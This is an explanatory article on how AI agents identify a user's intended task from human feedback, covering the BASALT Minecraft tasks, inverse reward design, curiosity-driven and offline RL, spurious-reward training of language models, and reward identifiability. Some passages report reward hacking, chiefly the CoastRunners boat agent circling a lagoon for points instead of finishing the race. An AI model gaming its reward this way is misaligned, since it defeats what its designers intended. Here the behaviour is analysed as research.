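# Identifying the Intended Task: Human Feedback for AI Agents in Open-Ended Environments

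## What it means for an agent to have many possible tasks

Task identification is the problem of working out which of many possible tasks a person wants an AI agent to do. An agent here is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, whether it moves a robot arm, plays a game or clicks through web pages. The problem arises when the agent could sensibly do many different things and nothing in its environment singles out the one its user has in mind. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it matters more as agents improve because a capable agent can get far into the wrong task.

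*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for a research competition, includes a task set in Minecraft, a video game where players dig, build, farm, explore or fight as they please in a world of blocks. The agent stands in steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball, and its user wants a waterfall and a scenic picture of it. Throwing the snowball counts as taking the picture. The agent can't tell from the hills or the buckets that the user wants a waterfall, because a player could also pour the water on a wheat field, or ignore it and look for diamonds, and either would be normal in Minecraft. That information has to come from the user.

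The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from, in this case the Minecraft world. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions in each situation. A reward function scores what happens at each step. An environment is open-ended if many different goals make sense in it and nothing about how it works makes any one of them the main goal.

The intended task is what the person wants done, including any stated or unstated limits on how the agent may do it. The user who asks for a waterfall presumably doesn't want the agent to flood anyone's house, and wouldn't think to say so. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent before buying the necklace. Alice's instruction is clear, but an agent could follow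 it exactly and still miss the intended task.

### Not knowing the task and not being able to do it

An agent that doesn't make the requested waterfall may be pursuing the wrong task, or it may be pursuing the right one but lack the skill. Practice at pouring water won't help if the agent is building a farm instead, and a clearer request won't help if it keeps falling off the cliff.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it misidentified the task or lacked the skill to do it. Shah and colleagues supplied a baseline agent trained by behavioural cloning, which means copying the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. On the waterfall task, this agent learned to go near waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but it rarely made one. They guess that this is because placing water accounts for a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. Lack of skill is the weaker explanation,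 since the agent had a bucket and emptying it takes a single action. But the agent was trained only to copy actions, with no separately stated goal, so it may be reading too much into its behaviour to say that it had settled on photographing existing waterfalls. A cleaner test would be to let the agent practise with a reward function that everyone accepts as correct and see whether it still fails, which would indicate a lack of skill.

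### Fixed rewards and what replaces them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the textbook version, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)], from the first step to the last. In this fixed-reward setting, the user has to define R before training starts, and success then means only a high total reward. This works very well when a program can check from the state of the game whether the goal has been met, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won. For the waterfall task, someone would have to write a program that takes the screen image as input and returns a number for how scenic it is.

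Learning from human feedback keeps most of this setup but learns the reward from people's judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes side by side. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on a predicted reward as it acts. The system also selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip in each pair. A second network, which predicts the reward, is trained to match the person's choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is far from clear how to write a reward function. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that a person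 defines and refines the objective during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs it in advance.

Shah and colleagues use "feedback" for any information about the designer's intent, which is broader than the usual sense of a reaction to something the agent has already done. The instruction "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it" therefore counts as human feedback, even though it arrives before the agent has moved. So do demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. (Kaufmann and colleagues use a narrower definition and leave pure learning from demonstrations out of their survey.) The broad sense is more useful for task identification because a written instruction also narrows down what the person wants. In this sense, an agent that follows typed requests relies on human feedback even if nobody ever rates its work. In the benchmark experiments of Christiano and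 colleagues, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, and its content reached the agent only through their choices between clips.

### The two BASALT criteria

Researchers had trained agents on human feedback for years before 2021. The BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) proposal added a set of tasks designed so that the agent does not have the goal in advance. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, stated two criteria for a realistic task in his *Alignment Newsletter*. It should be hard to write a reward function for, and the agent "could have" pursued many other goals in the same environment. The organisers chose four tasks and described each in a paragraph of plain English.

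- FindCave: the agent starts on a plain and has to explore until it finds a naturally generated cave.
- MakeWaterfall: this is the task described above. Judges consider whether the agent made a waterfall at all and how attractive the picture is.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: the agent starts in a village, builds a pen next to one of the houses and gets a pair of chickens, cows, sheep or pigs into it, so that they could breed.
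- BuildVillageHouse: the agent builds itself a new house in the style of the others in the village, without damaging the village in any way.

If nobody can write a reward function for a task, nobody can score it automatically, because, as Shah points out, any automatic score could itself serve as a reward function. So people have to judge the results. The organisers chose Minecraft because they needed an environment with many possible goals. Shah contrasts it with Pong, where a player either hits the ball back or dies.

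A commenter on the newsletter objected that parts of these tasks, such as finding water, seem easy for a program to check. Shah agreed that this is possible in Minecraft. The difficulty of writing a reward function depends on what information it can use. A program with access to the simulator's internal state could presumably confirm a cave easily, but doing so from the pixels on the screen would be harder. The organisers barred participants from extracting the internal state, reasoning that builders of real-world systems usually have no perfect simulator. Participants could use any other method, including hand-written reward functions, so the competition tested the organisers' claim about difficulty to some extent.

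A trained model can also serve as the reward function. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a model trained on a large collection of videos paired with text. It scores how well the last few frames of play match a goal stated in words, such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". This is easier than writing a reward function by hand, but someone still has to write the goal.

A task can meet either criterion without the other. Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo had one task, to race, and the track and rival cars left little doubt about it. But good racing includes sportsmanship, and *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains why that was hard to reward. The agent could detect that it had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame or whether the contact was bad enough for a penalty, which human stewards decide in real races. The reward was therefore hard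 to write even with hardly any competing goals, although the team did arrive at one that worked.

MineRL Diamond, BASALT's sister competition, uses the same Minecraft world, with all the same goals open to the agent. Unlike BASALT's tasks, however, each of its tasks comes with a known reward function, as Shah and colleagues note. Participants already knew what the organisers wanted, so their difficulty was getting an agent to do it with limited computing and practice.

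The waterfall task has both properties, and task identification is hard only when both are present. A developer with a good reward function could train the agent on it, however many other goals the environment allowed. And when an environment has only one sensible goal, an agent can make a lot of progress with very little information from its user.

### Reward as definition and reward as evidence

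In the broad sense of feedback, a reward function is feedback because somebody wrote it to convey what they wanted. An agent can interpret it in two ways, and a boat race illustrates the difference.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people understand the goal of CoastRunners, a boat racing game, as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to their reappearance. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

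If the score defines success, that agent did better than people do. Anyone who thinks it did badly is judging it by the intended task rather than the score. Its timing was excellent, so the problem was not a lack of skill.

The view that reward defines the goal has serious theoretical support in the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out what must be true of someone's goals for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it. If it holds for the boat race, some reward function captures what the researchers wanted, but that may not be the function they used, and they may not have been able to write the right one down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli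 and colleagues, 2017) observes that the standard formalism defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't specify where that function comes from.

A defender of fixed rewards can reply that the designers should have written a better one, and a known technique applies here. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and warns that such rewards can change which policy is best. Murphy gives a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. It rewards only changes in a fixed measure of progress, so a boat that circles back to where it began gets no extra reward overall. The boat would then gain nothing by circling in the lagoon. But this technique still requires a correct reward for finishing the task, and nobody has one for a scenic picture.

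Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose the other reading. The written reward is an observation about what the designer wants, made with certain situations in mind, and it may be wrong outside them. Their central assumption is that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that an agent would collect on average, in that environment, by following the written one, and β expresses how good the person is at designing rewards. The agent multiplies this by its prior, the probabilities it gave to the possible true rewards beforehand, and gets a new set of probabilities.

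Suppose the boat agent starts out assigning 50% probability to "finish the race" and 50% to "collect points". In ordinary races the same driving achieves both, so a designer who wanted either one might well choose the score as the reward, and the probabilities stay at about 50% each. An agent that takes the score literally would instead assign 100% to "collect points". If the boat then reaches a lagoon where circling scores more points than finishing, the two tasks require different actions, and an agent still at 50% has a reason to hold back or ask.

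"Inverse Reward Design" tests this idea in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer expects only grass and dirt on the way to a target, and writes a reward function that leaves out lava. When lava appears later, an agent that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. Another agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on lava fits the designer's choice equally well, so this agent goes around the lava if it plans for the worst of these possibilities. The same caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar good thing, such as a giant pot of gold.

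De Font Reaulx contrasts this view with the standard model, in which the agent both learns from the reward and aims at it. When rewards are treated as evidence, the target is hidden and rewards are observations of it. If those observations are perfect, the two models are the same, so fixed rewards are a special case of the evidence view.

The result depends heavily on what the agent assumes the designers were thinking about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the boat race to illustrate a loophole that appears after the reward is finished, but in the real game the lagoon was there from the start. If the agent assumes the designers had considered the whole game, including the lagoon, the same calculation gives the wrong answer, because people who knew about the loop and still chose the score presumably wanted points. The agent gets the right answer only if it assumes the designers had ordinary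 races in mind and never considered the lagoon.

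## When the environment, the data or the model already reveals the task

The case for human feedback in open-ended environments comes down to a short argument:

1. An open-ended environment admits many goals.
2. Nothing about how the environment works favours the intended one.
3. Nothing else the agent has, such as recorded data or earlier training, favours it either.
4. So the information about which goal is intended has to come from people.

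The conclusion follows from the premises, because an agent has only the environment, the data and its earlier training apart from what people tell it. The waterfall task seems to fit, at least for an agent that starts from nothing. But few agents start from nothing, and some environments are less neutral than they look. In experiments since 2018, researchers have removed the correct reward or replaced it with noise or even its opposite, and the agent often still did well.

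### Games and robots that give the goal away

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and kept the game score out of training altogether. The only reward was a measure of how badly the agent predicted what would happen next, which researchers call curiosity. One network, φ, compressed each screen into a list of numbers. Another, f, tried to predict the next list from the current screen x and the action a. The reward was the size of the error,

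r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the screen that actually came next. As f gets better at predicting familiar scenes, they earn less reward, so training pushes the agent towards situations it can't yet predict. Nothing in the formula refers to points, levels or winning.

The agents' scores went up anyway in many of the games. The agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when φ came from training a network to infer which action the agent had just taken, and in 70% when φ kept its random starting values. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., the agent completed several levels.

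In Breakout, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears and earns points. Each hit also leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so it earns curiosity reward too. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts easily, so losing earns very little curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are very good at guiding people through what they build. An agent that looks for new things will make progress if those things tend to lie further along in the game.

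Burda and colleagues had already removed a more direct hint, the signal that reinforcement-learning environments usually send when an episode ends, for example when the player dies. The agent can receive no reward after that signal. They point out that an agent that gets +1 for every step it is alive and 0 at death will score well in Breakout, because it can only stay alive by hitting the ball. The curiosity reward is never negative, so it would also have rewarded survival if they had kept the signal. Instead, they let the agent count the rewards it could expect after the restart, which made death just another event. The agent still avoided dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, where it could predict nearly everything.

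Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent can do when it is rewarded only for surviving. They studied a kind of imitation learning in which a network D estimates the probability that a step came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher for steps that look like the expert's. In one run, they used no demonstrations and an untrained D that always gave 0.5. The agent therefore got the same reward, −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, at every step, whatever it did, and could increase its total only by surviving longer. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling, it still scored about 1,000, which is roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent got by copying demonstrations.

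A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, which explains this result. With a constant reward c at each step, an episode of T steps gives a total reward of cT (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so if c is positive, the best policy is the one that keeps the robot up longest. Hopper's standard scoring includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that merely stood still would score about 1,000. The agent may therefore have learned to balance, which is only part of the intended task, without learning to walk.

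If c is negative, the best policy is the one that ends the episode soonest. That suits an agent that should finish a job quickly, but it would be hopeless for Hopper. Designers add survival bonuses and step penalties on purpose, but Kostrikov and colleagues were concerned that imitation methods introduce one or the other unintentionally. Since −log(1 − D) can never be negative, it always gives the agent an incentive to keep the episode going. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block, agents with this reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. An agent can keep collecting reward near the expert's path without finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that their method could infer from the demonstrations whether ending was good.

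So the second premise is false for Breakout and Hopper. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that neither environment is open-ended, and that the premise holds by definition for environments that are. But then somebody has to check whether a given environment is open-ended, and hints about the task are easy to miss. For example, a researcher who deletes Hopper's reward function hasn't removed the goal if a fall still ends the episode.

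Novelty is not always a reliable hint about the task. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, Burda and colleagues' agents did worse than random play, either because points had little to do with novelty or because the agents explored badly. The researchers also built a maze containing a television that the agent could control. The agent was rewarded for prediction error, so it could keep earning reward from the unpredictable screen without making progress through the maze.

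BASALT's organisers chose Minecraft partly in response to findings like these. A curious agent there would probably learn to avoid lava and might well wander into a cave. But because avoiding lava helps with nearly every goal, the agent can't infer from it whether its user wants a waterfall or an animal pen.

### Recorded data with the wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. Each recorded step lists a situation, the action taken, the reward and what happened next. This is a harder test of the third premise, because the recordings may favour a goal regardless of the rewards.

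Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the recordings but replaced each reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, agents trained on these false rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and better than an agent that only copied the recorded actions. Some beat agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on false rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of those rewards was designed to encourage that. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and found the effect on many datasets, but not all.

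Part of the explanation is pessimism, a standard feature of these algorithms. A fixed dataset can't show what happens after an action that nobody took, so the algorithm assumes the worst about it. A typical method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain that action in that situation. If every reward is zero, only the penalty is left to optimise, and the agent minimises it by staying where the data are plentiful. This requires planning ahead, since an action may be common in the data and still lead, ten steps later, to a situation the data don't cover. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving the constrained problem of getting as much of the labelled reward as possible without leaving the data.

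Staying within the data helps only if the data's limited coverage favours the intended task. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Touching the lava cut a recording short, while anyone who reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the long recordings are mostly successful. A pessimistic agent treats the missing remainder of a short recording as the worst possible outcome, and therefore heads for the key. It learned the same policy from zero, random and negated rewards. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed because it copied the bad recordings along with the good ones.

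Hopper works similarly. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer ones tend to have higher scores, and in one dataset score is almost proportional to length. When Li and colleagues trained on false rewards, they deleted the final step before each ending, so no label marked a fall as the end. The extreme case is a dataset containing only expert behaviour, where the agent can't stay within the data without acting like an expert.

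They describe a favourable dataset as having "positive data bias", which they measure by considering every policy that stays within the data and comes close to maximising some false reward. If even the policy that does worst by the true reward falls short of the best possible score by no more than a small amount ε, the bias is 1/ε. When the bias is large enough, the agent should do well by the true reward even if it is trained on a false one. When the bias is small, the agent needs a reward that distinguishes the good ways of staying within the data from the bad ones.

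This is also where the effect fails. In the datasets for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about the task. Agents trained with false rewards mostly did no better there than agents that copied the recorded behaviour. One HalfCheetah dataset mixes recordings with normalised scores from 0 to nearly 100, and performance on it got worse as the rewards moved further from the true ones. The same problem appeared for Hopper when the recordings came from many different policies. A diverse dataset, which researchers usually want, allows more kinds of behaviour that stay within the data, so the agent depends more on the reward.

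In an open-ended environment, this is fairly reassuring for the third premise. Recordings of people playing Minecraft as they please are very diverse, and an agent could stay within that data by farming, mining or building, so the data don't reveal which task is intended. Recordings of people making waterfalls do reveal the task, but somebody had to ask those people to make waterfalls, so the recordings are themselves human feedback in the broad sense of the term.

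### Coin flips for a language model

A language model has learned from a great deal of text before reward training, so it starts with more knowledge relevant to a task than an untrained game-playing agent does. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model its developers had already specialised in mathematics. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem, then raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the group's average and lowers that of the rest.

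Shao and colleagues trained a model with rewards decided by a coin flip instead of a checker. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only a particular wrong answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer that appeared in the requested box added 13.8.

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Researchers disagree about what that is and how training brings it out.

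Shao and colleagues' own explanation starts from Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training moves a probability. With a limit of 20% in either direction, a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.008 or 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping cuts off only the downward pushes. Random pushes would otherwise roughly cancel out, but clipping makes words that were already likely even more likely, which improves the model if its usual habits are good.

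Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the network's layers and argue that the middle layers retrieve memorised answers, while later layers adapt to what is retrieved. Shao and colleagues' own results fit the memorisation explanation in one respect. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

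Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a third explanation, based on the model's initial strength. They argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, that models outside the Qwen family can also gain, and that their own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. A coin flip does harm when it rewards a wrong answer or fails to reward a right one. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers to reward, so it is harmed less and is more likely to improve.

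Whatever the mechanism, the result doesn't generalize well to other models. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama and OLMo2 models (OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the dispute over mechanism open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination probably explains much of the headline gain, since the gains shrink on new questions. But it can't explain all of it, because random rewards sometimes help on freshly generated problems too.

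The reward doesn't identify the task in any of the three accounts. This isn't so surprising, because a maths problem in a prompt is already a clear request to solve it. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence against the third premise than they first appear, and they leave open how much the prompts contributed.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the prompts and kept the rewards random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 maths prompts. After training on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. A narrow set of prompts seems to strengthen whatever the model already tended to do on such prompts, for better or worse. OLMo 3 had no comparable head start in maths, and random-reward training on maths prompts reduced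 its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction following barely changed.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further and removed the maths problems too. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-2, which scored 20.5% on generated arithmetic problems, and trained it with coin-flip rewards on strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read. In one condition, the random tokens replaced the question in a template instructing the model to solve the maths problem, show its reasoning and mark its final answer. In the other, the entire prompt was random tokens. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while every measurement in every run without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

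The 68.5% is the best result from 32 runs with the maths instruction, which on average ended at 17.5%, slightly below where they began. Four runs gained more than ten points, while eight collapsed to 5% or less. The experiment provides fairly firm evidence that the instruction condition made the model change more, since 16 of these 32 runs moved by over ten points, up or down, compared with none of the 32 without the instruction. The evidence that it made improvement more likely is much weaker, since four successes against none could easily be chance (p = 0.125). Picking out the 68.5% model from the other 31 would also require an answer key.

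With those limits in mind, one interpretation is that the prompt, rather than the reward, specified the task. The template included an instruction to do maths, the model's earlier training had given it some ability to do so, and random updates occasionally made it do so more reliably. Mao and colleagues don't go this far. They mainly study how much performance further training can elicit from a model. They say the comparison supports an explanation based on task cues but doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the two conditions also used differently constructed gibberish. Another of their tests fits the interpretation. When they put unrelated general-knowledge questions inside the maths template, the best of 16 runs reached 86.5%, so the model didn't need maths problems to improve at maths.

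A finding about Qwen fits less well. Shao and colleagues' web page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one particular prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, and that was without any reward training. They describe the text of such prompts as irrelevant to the task. If irrelevant text can do that, some of what a prompt does has nothing to do with naming a task. (The test question was still in the prompt, so the model wasn't short of clues about what to do.)

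Mao and colleagues also have evidence on the rival explanations. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, from just before and just after a change in its training data, on the same answers, rewarded by the same coin flips. The later version gained more on average, by 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. Luck rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both versions, so that number can't explain the difference. The evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because only one of the six planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and a different rule for reading the model's final answer reversed which version started out ahead.

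### Taking the feedback away

These cases suggest a practical test, which is to train the agent once with the real feedback and again with the feedback removed or randomised, keeping everything else the same, and compare performance. If performance hardly falls, the agent was getting the task from somewhere else, and its success is little evidence of how well it learns from people. For the simulated robot that learned a backflip from people's choices between clips, the test would replace those choices with coin flips, and the robot would be very unlikely to still do a backflip.

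Li and colleagues propose a version of this for offline learning, and recommend running it alongside the usual evaluation. Train on zero, random and negated rewards, take the lowest of the three true scores, and compute

estimated bias = J\* / (J\* − lowest score),

where J\* is an estimate of the best achievable score. If J\* is 100 and the worst of the three agents scores 80, the estimate is 100/20 = 5. If the worst agent scores 20, it is 1.25. When the worst agent matches J\*, the estimate is infinite, and a benchmark built on that dataset can't distinguish an algorithm that uses rewards well from one that ignores them.

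How to remove the feedback depends on the algorithm. A constant positive reward is enough to keep a Hopper upright, but it has no effect under GRPO, which only compares answers with one another, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. Shao and colleagues confirmed that never giving a reward leaves the model unchanged, while giving one at random half the time, or even one time in a thousand, changes it. It makes sense to try more than one kind of false feedback, as Li and colleagues do, and to look for other hints that should also be removed, such as the signal that ends an episode.

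A result of "no difference" can also mislead, because the real feedback may never have had any effect. Clay and colleagues tried to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only a word-for-word match. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training, so it never earned the reward, and it still didn't produce the quotation afterwards. Scrambling the reward would have changed nothing, but that would not show that the model already knew the task. The test is informative when the agent does well with the real feedback.

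In a critique of claims like Shao and colleagues', Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reward training is supposed to improve a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one given a few worked examples in its prompt. That comparison takes almost no extra work. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers routinely report results with random rewards, on more than one family of models and on tests newer than the models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, for which random rewards are known to look effective. The spread of outcomes in Mao and colleagues' work is also a reason to average several runs, since a reader could conclude that the reward was unnecessary from their best run alone, or the opposite from a collapsed one.

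Even a large fall in performance has more than one explanation. At the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-2 scored 2.5% on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The feedback mattered, but the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem in both conditions, so the correct rewards probably helped the model do the task or present its answers properly more than they helped it identify the task. A better test of whether an agent learns the task from feedback is to keep the environment fixed and give the agent feedback for a different task. If it still does the old task, it wasn't relying on the feedback to find out what to do.

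### Users who want something unusual

This may not be a problem, because if the game, the recordings or the model already point to what the user wants, the user doesn't have to explain it. Most people who run a walking robot want it to stay upright, and most people who type in a maths problem want the right answer.

Li and colleagues see it as an opportunity, and suggest collecting data with a deliberate bias so that an agent behaves well even when its reward is imperfect. They also show that a pessimistic agent trained only on safe situations will tend to stay in them. On safety benchmarks, they deleted every recorded step that carried a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed comparably to the best specialised safety algorithms, although they still struggled on some tasks. This matters for the intended task too, because the limits people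 forget to mention are often ones that nearly everyone shares. For example, an agent trained only on data in which houses are left standing may leave them standing without being told.

Problems arise when the user wants something that the designers, the people who made the recordings or the people who wrote the training text did not have in mind. Suppose an engineer wants the Hopper to fall over, to test a new protective shell. Because episodes end when the robot falls, any positive reward for each step will teach it to stay upright, and the engineer may have to change the rules of the environment before the feedback has much effect. Kostrikov and colleagues documented this problem with a robot arm. The people who gave the 600 demonstrations wanted the job finished, but the form of the reward favoured carrying on and outweighed the demonstrations.

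Recorded data can interfere just as badly. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias may run against what the user intends, and that even the correct reward then won't produce the right behaviour. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything the recordings don't contain, so if they all show water poured down a cliff, it has a strong reason not to dig the user a dry moat. Similarly, a teacher might make the unusual request that a language model write plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz, but training that strengthens the model's existing habits will make it better at giving right answers. Chatbots also tend to fill the gaps in a request with whatever the average user would prefer.

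An agent that follows its user's feedback and an agent that does the usual task regardless of feedback will behave identically as long as users want the usual task. A developer could test both on a hundred ordinary requests and find no difference.

In most of these experiments, the information about the goal did come from people, so the conclusion of the four-step argument is closer to the truth than its premises. People decided that a fall should end the episode, laid out the levels of Super Mario Bros., and wrote the instruction to solve the maths problem. But apart from the author of a prompt, most of them were not the agent's user, and they made their choices before the user had asked for anything. An agent can rely on those choices for goals that users share, but an engineer who wants the robot to fall over has to say so.

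## What feedback leaves undetermined

An agent may be unable to work out the intended task however much feedback a person gives, because several tasks can fit everything the person has said and done. A reward function is identifiable from a source of data if unlimited data from that source would single it out. It is partly identifiable if several candidates would remain, in which case more data of the same kind won't determine which one is correct. How much this matters depends on what the agent would do under each remaining candidate.

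### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to check what feedback leaves undetermined. They treat a source of data as a function f from a reward function to the data that a person with that reward would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the behaviour of someone pursuing R. Reward functions with the same f(R) form a group, and no amount of this kind of data is enough to tell the members of a group apart.

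A second function, g, takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer needs it for, such as the best policy in a particular environment. Let R\* be the true reward and R′ the one the agent has learned. The ambiguity is harmless when

f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*).

All reward functions that would have produced the same data must lead to the same result, because an algorithm that fits the data perfectly could end up with any of them.

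A stripped-down version of the waterfall task makes this concrete. The agent starts in a valley with full buckets. Two steps take it up a slope to the edge of a high cliff, where it tips out its buckets automatically and the episode ends. A person demonstrates the task on many maps like this, and always walks straight to the cliff. At least four reward functions fit these demonstrations:

- the plain reward gives 10 points for making a waterfall;
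- the doubled reward gives 20 points for making a waterfall;
- the shaped reward gives 10 points for making a waterfall and adds potential shaping, a correction at every step;
- the cliff reward gives 10 points for reaching a high cliff, with or without water.

Skalse and colleagues discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number γ below 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a 10-point waterfall on the second step is worth 9 points at the start.

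Potential shaping is the technique that would have stopped the racing boat from profiting by going in circles. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). On the way from the valley to the cliff, the extra rewards are

- first step: γΦ(slope) − Φ(valley)
- second step, discounted once: γ × [γΦ(cliff) − Φ(slope)] = γ²Φ(cliff) − γΦ(slope)

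The two slope terms cancel, and Φ(cliff) is zero because the episode ends there, so the sum is −Φ(valley). If the potential is 2 in the valley and 5 on the slope, the agent gains 2.5 on the first step and loses 4.5 on the second, for a total of −2. The intermediate terms cancel in the same way on longer routes, and even an agent that wanders forever loses 2 in the limit. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every route from the valley by the same amount, so it can't change which route is best.

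Now put the agent on a new map, where its buckets start out empty and there is a pond one step away from the valley in the other direction. These are the discounted totals for each reward function:

| Reward function | Old map: climb | Old map: never climb | New map: climb at once | New map: fill buckets, then climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Doubled | 18 | 0 | 0 | 14.58 |
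| Shaped | 7 | −2 | −2 | 5.29 |
| Cliff | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7.29 |

All four rewards favour climbing on the old map. On the new map, an agent with the plain, doubled or shaped reward fetches water first, while an agent with the cliff reward climbs immediately with empty buckets. Nobody in the demonstrations reached a cliff without water, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about how that outcome should be rewarded.

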